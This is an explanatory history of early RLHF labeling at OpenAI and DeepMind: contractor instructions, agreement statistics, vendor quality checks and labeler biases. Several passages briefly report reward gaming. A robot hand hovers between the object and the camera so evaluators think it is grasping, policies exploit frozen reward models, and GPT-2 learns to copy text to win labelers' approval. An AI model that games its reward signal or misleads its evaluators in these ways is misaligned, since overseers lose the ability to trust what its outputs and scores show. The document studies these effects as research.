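# Early human feedback labeler teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, 2017 to 2022

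## What the labelers did and how their agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare two outputs, such as two summaries of one article, and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method is now a standard step in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Much of its early development took place between 2017 and 2022 at OpenAI in San Francisco, DeepMind in London, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

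OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all paid people to judge data. Research papers call these people contractors, annotators, raters or workers. Here, "labeler" means anyone paid to produce or judge data for training or testing a model.

A laboratory can find labelers in three ways. It can hire freelancers directly, for instance through the website Upwork, and have its own staff write the instructions, test the applicants and check the work. It can pay a labeling vendor, such as Scale AI, to recruit and manage labelers. Or it can post tasks on an open crowd platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where registered workers, called crowdworkers, choose which tasks to do. An in-house team can give the highest quality and security but takes more effort to run and is harder to enlarge, according to Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), a white paper that draws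 on interviews and workshops with people in the industry. A vendor may also post tasks on a crowd platform, sometimes without its client's knowledge.

### Goals that people can recognize but not write down

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. After acting, the system receives a number called a reward, and it shifts toward the behavior that earned more. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most of what people want from a machine has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought learning from comparisons to modern deep learning, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. The robot may satisfy a rough formula and still ruin the egg. Yet anyone can look at two plates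 of eggs and say which is better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same research, called a simulated robot's backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

Researchers had long graded computer-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score in a pair was also the one their labelers preferred. The two matched about 57% of the time for summaries from their simpler models and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from their best ones.

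A demonstration is an example of the desired behavior, which a person writes or performs and a model imitates. Demonstrations are useful, but people can't easily demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape. Writing a good answer also takes longer than choosing between two. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a model trained to reproduce human text is penalized no more for inventing a fact than for picking a different synonym, and that it learns from poor examples as well as good ones.

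Laboratories could also have asked labelers for scores out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent answers when they compared two clips than when they scored each clip alone.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Work on a language model usually begins with demonstrations. Engineers take a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection and train it further on examples that people wrote, so that it makes a passable attempt at the task. The result is the first version of the policy, the model that does the writing (or, in a game, the acting). A game-playing policy can skip this stage and start from random moves. Then comes a loop:

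1. The policy produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, or two short stretches of play.
2. A labeler judges which is better. This judgment is a comparison.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to all the comparisons so far. For text, this is commonly a copy of the language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, and training adjusts it until the outputs that labelers chose tend to get the higher numbers.
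4. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's number as its reward.

The improved policy produces new outputs and the loop starts again. Some laboratories collected labels continuously while the policy trained (online collection). Others collected a large set of labels, retrained the policy, and then collected the next set (batched collection).

The reward model makes the scheme affordable, because reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than anyone could pay people to give. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model graded the rest. A labeler's habits, good or bad, therefore affect the grading of far more items than the labeler saw.

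A reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those it was trained on. A policy optimized hard enough against it will find outputs that score well but read badly. For language models, engineers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's word choices move away from those of the model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues gradually weakened this penalty. Labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until higher scores from the reward model corresponded to lower ratings from labelers.

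### The preference formula

Step 3 rests on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(A) and r(B) be the reward model's scores for outputs A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap between scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Chess ratings also use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

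Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each label pushes the two scores apart or together, with a strength equal to the probability that the formula gave to the opposite choice. In the example, a label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. Careless labels therefore do the most damage where the answer is most obvious. If A really is better, one mistaken label pushes almost three times as hard as a correct one, and at a gap of 3 it pushes about twenty times as hard.

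For example, if ten labelers judge the same pair and nine choose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If one of those nine hits the wrong button, the split becomes eight to two and the gap drops to the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4.

However, laboratories seldom collected ten labels for a pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one, to cover more pairs. When a pair has only one label, a mistake can be corrected only by correct labels on similar pairs, and this may not happen. Reward models tend to memorize wrong labels, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), and a policy can then exploit the resulting blind spots.

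Christiano and colleagues guarded against this in the formula itself by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler had answered at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one option is clearly better. Under this assumption, a wrong label on a pair with a reward gap of 6 produces a gradient of about 0.04, compared with nearly 1 under the plain formula.

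### Agreement rates and chance

There is no answer key for which of two summaries is better, so laboratories checked labels mainly by giving the same items to two people. The agreement rate is the share of those items on which both people made the same choice. Researcher-labeler agreement is this rate when one of the two is a researcher and the other a labeler.

Some agreement comes free. Two people who toss coins over a two-way choice will match half the time. With four options and random picks they match a quarter of the time, and with k options 1/k of the time. A rate of 60% is therefore poor on pairs and respectable on a four-way choice. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the usual correction:

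corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

This measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two people achieved. Observed agreement of 73% on pairs becomes (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46, and 60% on a four-way choice becomes nearly the same, 0.47.

Using 1/k for chance agreement assumes that a guesser is equally likely to pick any option. This is reasonable for comparisons if the software shuffles which output appears first, but it fails badly when one answer is much more common than the other. If labelers have to flag offensive replies and 95% of replies are harmless, two people who each flag 5% at random will agree on 90.5% of replies. The assumption is also easy to abuse. Adding a third button that nobody ever presses lowers chance agreement from a half to a third, so the same 73% now corrects to 0.60. Artstein and Poesio discuss other corrections, including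 Cohen's kappa, that estimate chance agreement from how often people actually used each option.

Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison that either person called a tie. That probably raises the agreement rate, because those are the pairs on which people would otherwise have disagreed.

### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate of 73% sounds low. It looks better after a little algebra. On a two-way choice, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each matches the correct answer with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then

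agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives p of about 0.84, so two people who disagree on 27% of the items may each be right about five times out of six.

| Agreement rate, two options | Corrected for chance | Implied accuracy of each person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 77% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% |

The last column assumes that the two people are equally accurate and do better than chance. (Two people who are each wrong 84% of the time also agree on 73% of items.) Equal accuracy is doubtful when one of them is a researcher. If the researcher is never wrong, 73% agreement means that the labeler is right 73% of the time, and we can't distinguish this case from equal accuracy using the agreement rate alone. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, a paper by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell on computer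 classifiers, shows that the accuracy of each of three judges can be calculated from their agreement rates if their errors are independent. The paper adds that errors are not independent in most practical applications.

Data from Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough test of how well the model fits real labelers. Their labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies p of about 0.83. At that accuracy, the majority verdict of three labelers should be right about 92% of the time and should match an equally accurate researcher on about 78% of items. The measured agreement with researchers was 77%, up from 72% for a single labeler.

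Using one p for every item is still a simplification, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than clear ones. At the extreme, if 44% of comparisons were obvious to everybody and the rest were coin tosses, agreement would also be 72%. But extra votes don't help with a coin toss, so a majority of three would still match the researchers only 72% of the time. The measured rise to 77% is evidence against this extreme case, but it isn't decisive, because other agreement rates from the same project have standard errors of two to four points.

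### What agreement cannot show

Without the assumption of independence, an agreement rate limits how high accuracy can be but barely limits how low. When two people disagree on a two-way choice with a right answer, one of them is wrong. At 73% agreement this happens on 27% of items, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 86.5%. Their answers on the items where they agree could all be right or all be wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare shared mistakes to those of two witnesses who have the same prejudice and are both wrong about what they saw.

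Two labelers who always choose the longer answer agree 100% of the time, but if the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, each of them is right only 60% of the time. Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labelers on OpenAI's summarization project tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the models drifted to the longest length allowed. That preference may have been a bias or a fair taste for completeness, and an agreement rate can't show which.

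Agreement between labelers and researchers doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a labeler who learns the researchers' taste also learns their errors. How much this matters depends on what the laboratory wants. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that were good by their own judgment, so agreement with the researchers was close to the goal. A laboratory that wants true answers to medical questions needs another way to check its labels.

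There may also be no correct answer for p to refer to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that RLHF assumes each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling people who disagree recovers a true signal. Two labelers who disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about religion may both be reporting their values accurately, but the agreement rate counts their disagreement the same way it counts a misclick.

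## 2017 to 2019: contractors judging games and robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, trained policies using people's judgments of short clips from seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. They chose tasks that already had a reward formula, which summaries and conversations lack. They hid the formula from the policy, even blacking out the score on the Atari screen, and used it only to measure how well the policy ended up performing. This let them test how useful the human labels were without relying on agreement rates, and they did not report any.

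### Spreadsheet slots and arrow keys

Most of the labels came from contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the training algorithm. Christiano and colleagues thank Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards, Heather Tran and other contractors, but they don't say how many there were or where they found them, and they don't describe any screening test.

The researchers published the contractors' instructions in an appendix. A contractor booked a slot in a shared spreadsheet, opened a web address around that time, and saw two clips of one to two seconds each. The instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen". The left and right arrow keys chose a clip, the up key recorded a tie, and the down key meant "can't tell". In the training data, the researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out "can't tell" answers. Each answer took three to five seconds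 on average.

Sometimes the server ran out of clips. Contractors who got none for more than a couple of minutes could message "@tom" on Slack. This was presumably Tom Brown, one of the OpenAI authors. The instructions mention no other contact with a researcher. Contractors who were unsure about a clip could press the "can't tell" key.

Each task came with a sentence or two of guidance. In Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, the first priority was for the robot's center to move to the right, and height broke ties. In Reacher, where a robot arm had to bring its tip close to a red dot, contractors were to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance for the whole clip over one that was near for a while and then far. Contractors on the Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. They also had to ignore anything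 outside the clip, such as how many lives the player had left. They were to rate a clip that showed the player's death "definitely bad" and treat one that began after the death as average play.

Christiano and colleagues chose the length of the clips based on how long labelers took to judge them. Labelers needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips, but for longer clips the time per judgment grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers looked for the shortest length at which this held, and used 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. OpenAI also released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the system with a web page where anyone could give this kind of feedback.

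### Who judged which tasks

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough to teach even a new behavior such as a backflip. According to the paper it announced, its authors provided the backflip labels. Authors also judged two of the standard robot tasks, for lack of time.

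| Task | Who judged the clips | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Six robot tasks, including Hopper and Ant | Contractors | 700 each |
| Reacher and Cheetah | An author | 700 each |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 each |
| Backflip | Authors | 900 |
| Running on one leg | Authors | 800 |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | Authors | About 1,300 |

Contractors therefore made about 42,700 of the roughly 47,000 comparisons. At three to five seconds each, these would have taken 36 to 59 hours, or about one to one and a half weeks of full-time work for one person.

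The last three rows matter because they are the only tasks that had no existing reward formula, and the method is meant for such tasks. For comparison, OpenAI staff wrote a formula for the backflip. That took two hours and produced a less elegant flip than judging clips did in under an hour. But the person who judged those clips had helped design the experiment. The 2017 results show that outsiders can teach a task that already has a reward formula and that researchers can teach one that doesn't, but they don't show whether outsiders can teach the second kind. The contractors' instructions include a line on driving level with other cars in Enduro, so some contractors may have tried that task, but the published result comes from the researchers' labels.

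### Human labels against perfect labels

To assess the contractors' work, Christiano and colleagues ran the same training with a synthetic labeler, a program that looked up the hidden reward and always chose the clip with the higher total. A large weakness of the comparison is that each human result comes from a single run, while each synthetic curve averages five runs for the robots or three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results vary considerably from run to run, so a small gap between human and synthetic labels on any one task means little.

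On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did significantly better. At least some of that advantage came from the contractors' instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. The hidden formula also contained a bonus for staying upright, but a cruder one.

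On Atari, training with 5,500 human labels worked about as well as training with the same number of error-free synthetic labels, or slightly worse. The results were often similar to those from about 3,300 synthetic labels, or 40% fewer.

In Enduro, a driving game, the player scores by overtaking other cars. A policy that starts with random moves hardly ever overtakes, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. Labelers rewarded any progress toward passing a car, and the policy trained on their feedback beat one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. A peer reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that something similar might explain other surprising results, because people may judge a clip by how promising the situation looks as well as by the points scored in it.

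In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the color of the blocks it lands on. The policy never got past the first level with human labels, but with synthetic labels it eventually did nearly as well as it did with the real score. Christiano and colleagues thought short clips of Qbert might be confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

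The researchers offered three possible reasons why contractors fell short of the synthetic labeler on Atari: they made mistakes, contractors on the same run judged by different standards, and they worked at an uneven pace. The experiments don't separate the effects of these three factors. If two contractors had labeled some of the same clips, their agreement rate would have helped measure how much their standards differed.

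Some evaluator errors had more to do with what evaluators could see than with their care or skill. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI staff fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

### Why the timing of labels mattered

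An uneven pace mattered because the comparisons were collected during training, and labels on the policy's early mistakes were of little help once it had stopped making them. The researchers therefore scheduled the labeling. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from a policy that moved at random, and the rate of labeling then declined as training went on.

The synthetic labeler could keep to this schedule exactly, but contractors working in booked slots could not. When labels arrive in a burst, many of them cover the same point in training, and the policy then keeps training without new ones. So few people worked on a task that one person's hours could affect the results. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular learning curve for Hopper to one contractor who departed from the usual labeling schedule.

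Results were worse when the researchers collected all the synthetic labels for Pong at the start of training and none later. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper at DeepMind, explained in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that this happens because the reward model keeps giving confident scores to unfamiliar behavior, with no indication that those scores are unreliable.

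### Five hours of labor and one day of computing

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari experiment. Renting a machine like theirs cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing came to roughly $25. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that is about $36, or 0.7 cents a label.

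The calculation assumes a label every 3.6 seconds for five hours without a break. At five seconds a label, the same 5,000 would take nearly seven hours and cost about $50. The calculation also leaves out the five minutes of practice, the waiting for clips, and the time researchers spent writing instructions and keeping the spreadsheet. It uses the minimum wage as a stand-in for the contractors' pay, which the footnote doesn't give.

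None of this undermines the researchers' conclusion, which needed only rough figures. Human labeling and computing cost about the same, so reducing the number of labels further could not make an experiment much cheaper.

### DeepMind's contractors in 2018

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues estimated that a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Games that require exploration posed a second problem, because a policy that wanders at random rarely does anything good for labelers to pick out.

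Ibarz and colleagues, a team of four researchers at DeepMind and two at OpenAI, dealt with both problems by adding demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The policy first imitated the tester and then improved through comparisons. On Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game full of traps, comparisons alone had led to no progress.

Most of these experiments again used a synthetic labeler. For the rest, the team hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them, as in 2017, to judge only what was visible in the clip. The contractors supplied either 3,400 or 6,800 labels per game. Ibarz and colleagues reported a pace of 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. At that pace, the 5,000 labels in the 2017 footnote would have cost $48.

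Contractors spread the nine hours of labeling over short sessions, judging a new set of clips about every six hours. The policy went through about 12 of its 500 rounds of training in each six-hour interval, so a full run must have lasted around ten days and included some forty sessions. Going by the published schedule, the sessions also got shorter, from about 560 judgments, or three quarters of an hour, in the first session after an initial set of 500 labels to about 60 judgments, or under five minutes, in the last.

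Human and synthetic labels worked about equally well in most games. Human labels worked better only in Beamrider, a shooting game, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

### Labelers who wanted something else

Part of the explanation is that the labelers' preferences differed from the games' scoring. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model learned this preference, and the policy learned that letting the ball drop sometimes earned more reward, because the restart offered an easy hit. The score in Montezuma's Revenge does not penalize dying, but labelers marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became passive.

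This labeling is hard to fault. The Pong clips lasted 1.7 seconds, and many must have shown a hit but no point, so labelers often had only hits to judge by. The 2017 instructions also described a death as "definitely bad" and, for Breakout, listed hitting the ball ahead of breaking the blocks. The 2018 contractors probably worked from the same guide, though this isn't certain. If they did, they were following instructions, and the researchers' wording was partly at fault.

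Labelers also tried to help the policy explore. Ibarz and colleagues looked through the labels and found that labelers preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These hints created what the researchers called "reward pits", which trapped the policy in repetitive and fruitless behavior, although the researchers had expected them to be useful in games that demand exploration. Presumably the reward model learned that the movement itself was good, so the policy could collect reward by repeating it without making progress in the game.

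Yet the same kind of help had worked in Enduro in 2017, possibly because a car that keeps gaining on the car ahead will soon pass it, so following the hint also achieves the goal. A character that keeps walking toward a door may instead walk into the wall beside it, and a labeler who sees less than two seconds of play can't tell which will happen.

### How many labels were mistakes

Contractors may also have made ordinary slips. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their preference formula, which assumes that about 5% of labels are wrong even on the clearest pairs. They reported no measurement to support this figure. Ibarz and colleagues kept the same correction a year later and reported a mistake rate of 5% to 10% in their human experiments, so the 2017 assumption was about right or somewhat too low. They don't explain how they counted mistakes. If they counted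 labels that disagreed with the game's score as mistakes, the figure includes some labels that the contractor would have defended.

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much harm such an error rate does by making their synthetic labeler give wrong answers at various rates and training policies on the results. At the rates they had observed in people, performance hardly dropped in most games but dropped sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips contain none and give the reward model little information, which may be why a few wrong labels on the informative pairs did so much damage.

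Random labeling errors can therefore explain part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge but little of the failures in Pong and Breakout, where the labels were consistently skewed in one direction. Measuring how often labelers agreed would not have revealed a preference they shared.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested training without a labeler. They froze finished reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the new policies found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When labeling continued during training, such loopholes didn't last, because clips of the bad behavior soon reached a labeler who marked them down. In these experiments, continued labeling was useful even when the labelers got one label in ten or twenty wrong.

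### Drawing a reward for real robots

In March 2018, Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he wanted to go beyond the two-clip format and "take feedback in a way that humans want to give it", for instance by letting someone watch a video and point out which parts looked good or bad. The following year, a DeepMind team that did not include him built a similar system for a robot arm.

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot arm that lifted and stacked blocks and picked up cloth. An annotator opened a video of one attempt, typically 20 seconds long, and drew a curve beneath it with the mouse. The curve's height showed how close the robot was to finishing the task at each moment, and a green band at the top meant success. Annotators could move back and forth through the video as they drew,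 and one person could label hundreds of frames a minute.

Cabi and colleagues variously call the people who drew the curves "human experts", annotators and users. They don't say how many there were or how they found them. They thank DeepMind colleagues for steering the robot by remote control to produce demonstrations. Some of them may also have drawn curves, but the acknowledgments don't mention drawing.

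A curve provides far more information than a comparison, which gives only one answer about two clips. A 20-second attempt has 200 time steps, which form 19,900 possible pairs, and a single curve puts nearly all of those pairs in order. In principle, it also shows how much better one moment is than another, which a comparison can't show.

That last advantage didn't hold up in practice. Annotators agreed well on which moments of a video were better, but they were often inconsistent about scale, and one might rate as half finished what another rated as nearly done. Christiano and colleagues had found the same problem with scores for clips. Cabi and colleagues therefore discarded most of the scale information. They trained the reward model to recognize success and to put two moments from the same video in the right order whenever the drawn heights differed by more than a fifth of the full range.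 Drawing was thus a very fast way to collect comparisons, but only between moments of the same attempt.

Annotators drew between 585 and 1,201 curves for each of the three main tasks. As with the Atari games, early reward models gave high scores to unwanted behavior, which Cabi and colleagues called "delusions". An annotator then drew curves for videos that showed the delusion, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough. In the easiest test conditions, the finished policies lifted a block in 80% of attempts and stacked one in 60%.

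Drawing progress makes sense only for tasks that have a beginning and an end. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use for walking, where the body keeps returning to the same position, or for tasks where the right speed varies. Several of the 2017 robot tasks were like this, and contractors had judged them by comparing two clips and pressing an arrow key.

In their last experiment, Cabi and colleagues had a person annotate while the robot learned to plug a USB stick into a computer. After 100 demonstrations with curves, the robot practiced for eight hours while the person watched for errors and added about 65 new curves. By the end it succeeded more than 80% of the time, averaged over three repetitions of the experiment.

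## 2019: a labeling vendor and the first language model experiments

In the 2017 experiments, contractors booked slots in a spreadsheet and could message a researcher on Slack. When OpenAI moved from games to language in 2019, it bought its labels from Scale AI, a San Francisco vendor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had introduced earlier that year, on choices that freelancers made through Scale AI. Three of the paper's eight authors, including Paul Christiano, had also worked on the 2017 paper.

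The team gave GPT-2 four tasks. Two were to continue a short passage from a book, one in a positive and happy way and the other in a vividly descriptive way. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. A labeler read the source text and picked the best of four outputs. Offering four options instead of two yields more information per reading of a long post, since each pick shows that the labeler preferred one text to three others.

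The preference formula extends easily to four options:

P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D)))

If A scores 2 and the other three options each score 1, the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 48%, compared with 73% if there were only one other option, also scoring 1.

In an earlier version of the task, labelers gave ratings from 1 to 10. The scores were inconsistent between labelers, as in the robot experiments, and drifted as the model's writing changed. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless labeler could also go unnoticed by entering 7s and 8s.

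### Scale's hidden tests

OpenAI's software sent Scale an opening text with four outputs, and Scale returned a number from 0 to 3. The researchers explained each task with a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 example comparisons of their own. Ziegler and colleagues don't say how many freelancers took part or what Scale paid them.

Scale ran the quality checks, which worked as follows:

1. Scale taught the task to a small group of labelers whom it already trusted.
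2. These labelers judged a large set of outputs from the original GPT-2. Where several of them agreed, the item became a benchmark, with their shared choice as the correct answer.
3. Scale mixed the benchmarks in with the real items that it sent to freelancers. At the start of training, freelancers had no way to tell them apart.
4. Software estimated each freelancer's reliability from the benchmark answers. The estimate also helped determine how often that person got another benchmark.
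5. Scale removed freelancers who did badly and threw away their labels.

Scale sometimes also compared labels with a small set the researchers had made. The extra questions cost money, and in a short experiment they could easily outnumber the labels OpenAI used.

In a November 2019 blog post, *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, Scale AI described the problem as maintaining quality "without having labelers check each other's work". One principle in the post was to rely on the people the company trusted most. The next month, Scale applied for a patent on a similar method. *Automatic Benchmarking of Labeling Tasks* (Herman, Bubna and colleagues, 2022) describes it mainly for images and sensor data from vehicles. The system takes labels from high performers, drops the outliers, combines the rest into a benchmark and scores other people against it. Ziegler and colleagues thank two of the inventors,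 Akshat Bubna and Shariq Hashme, for their work on the data.

Such benchmarks tend to be easy because trusted labelers agree most often on items with an obvious answer. A freelancer can therefore pass the tests and still be poor at close calls. The tests can also miss any bad habit that the trusted labelers share.

Most figures for labeling speed come from Scale's marketing. Scale AI claims about 5,000 labels an hour and about a million data points a week in *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*. Working around the clock at 5,000 labels an hour would produce 840,000 a week, so the weekly figure is at best rounded up generously. If the hourly figure is right, Scale could have supplied the 60,000 labels for one of OpenAI's larger experiments in 12 hours.

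### Labels that the model had already learned from

Scale had to work quickly because the researchers believed at first that online collection, meaning labeling the policy's latest writing during training, was essential. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a run as the labels came in. A batch typically took about half an hour to come back, according to the researchers' 2019 OpenAI post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*.

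Hidden tests take time to identify bad labelers. Suppose one item in five is a benchmark and a freelancer who clicks at random is right a quarter of the time. After four benchmarks, the freelancer still has a 26% chance of having answered at least half of them correctly. After twenty, the chance is 1.4%, but by then the freelancer has labeled 80 real items.

If Scale had held the labels back, it could have deleted those 80 labels. In the online system, some of them might already have gone into the reward model by the time Scale identified the freelancer as a poor labeler. Retraining the reward model from scratch without them would have removed their effect on it, but the policy would already have been trained on its scores. Ziegler and colleagues often noticed a drop in label quality only after a training run had finished, sometimes long after.

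The benchmarks also became less useful as the policy's writing changed, because they came from the original GPT-2. Freelancers could in principle learn to spot them, and the benchmarks tested less and less of the skill that the real items required.

Ziegler and colleagues planned to switch to batched collection, which would give the vendor more time to label each batch and check it before training. They had used the same half-hour deadline for their offline runs, in which labelers judged only the original model's writing, so comparing online with offline runs doesn't show how much harm the deadline did.

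### 5,000 choices for style

In the two style tasks, a majority of three labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices to the original GPT-2 on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement, and online collection made no difference.

The team also trained a version of GPT-2 to write text that a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, would score as positive. Labelers preferred the output of the model trained on human choices for 77% of passages, even though the classifier could score as many texts as the researchers wanted.

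However, Scale's labelers both provided the training data and judged the model's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the model has learned to please the labelers, but not that the labelers wanted the right thing.

### 60,000 labels and a model that copied

The summaries needed far more labels, and here online collection seemed to help. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the online model to the offline one 64% of the time according to the paper's results table, but 71% according to its introduction.

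The labelers preferred summaries by the model trained online on 60,000 labels over human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries word for word from the source, compared with about 1% and 3% in the human-written summaries.

The model copied selectively. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the model may not have learned this from the labelers. Labelers still preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied by a simple program, to the trained model's summary for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

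Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is a safe way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but none against copying. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers chose them and training reinforced copying. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original GPT-2. A version trained first on human-written summaries and then on labels copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

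This explains why copying beat bad paraphrase, but not why it beat human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labelers used copying as a quick check, since it takes much less time to see that a sentence appears in the article than to work out whether a paraphrase is fair. OpenAI's post describes this shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it".

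The second explanation is an inference from the labelers' choices, since the researchers present no data on how labelers worked or how long they took. Some of the human summaries were also weak. Reddit users had summarized their own posts, and one summed up a long post about a singer as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The model's summaries were usually longer, and labelers looking for "the important points" may have preferred the extra detail. Still, the human-written news summaries were more careful, and labelers preferred the copies to those as well.

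### Who agreed with whom

For 5% of the items, the researchers collected answers from five different labelers. After the experiments, they sampled 100 of these items and had two authors answer them too. An appendix to the paper gives the results. Answers picked at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Pair | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
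| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text contradicts this table by giving 38% and 46% as the rates at which authors agreed with labelers. In the table, those are the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The table is probably right, because it is next to the description of the measurement and lists all three rates separately. In either version, the authors agreed with each other much more often than with the labelers.

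For the summaries, it matters which version is right. The earlier link between agreement and accuracy can be adapted to four options by assuming that mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong ones:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²/3

If the authors' standard is correct, their 61% agreement with each other on summaries implies that each author was right about 77% of the time. Labelers matched an author on 38% of summaries, which implies that they were right about 44% of the time. Two such labelers would agree on only 30% of summaries if their mistakes were independent, but the table shows 46%. For happy continuations, the same calculation predicts 35% agreement between labelers, close to the measured 38%.

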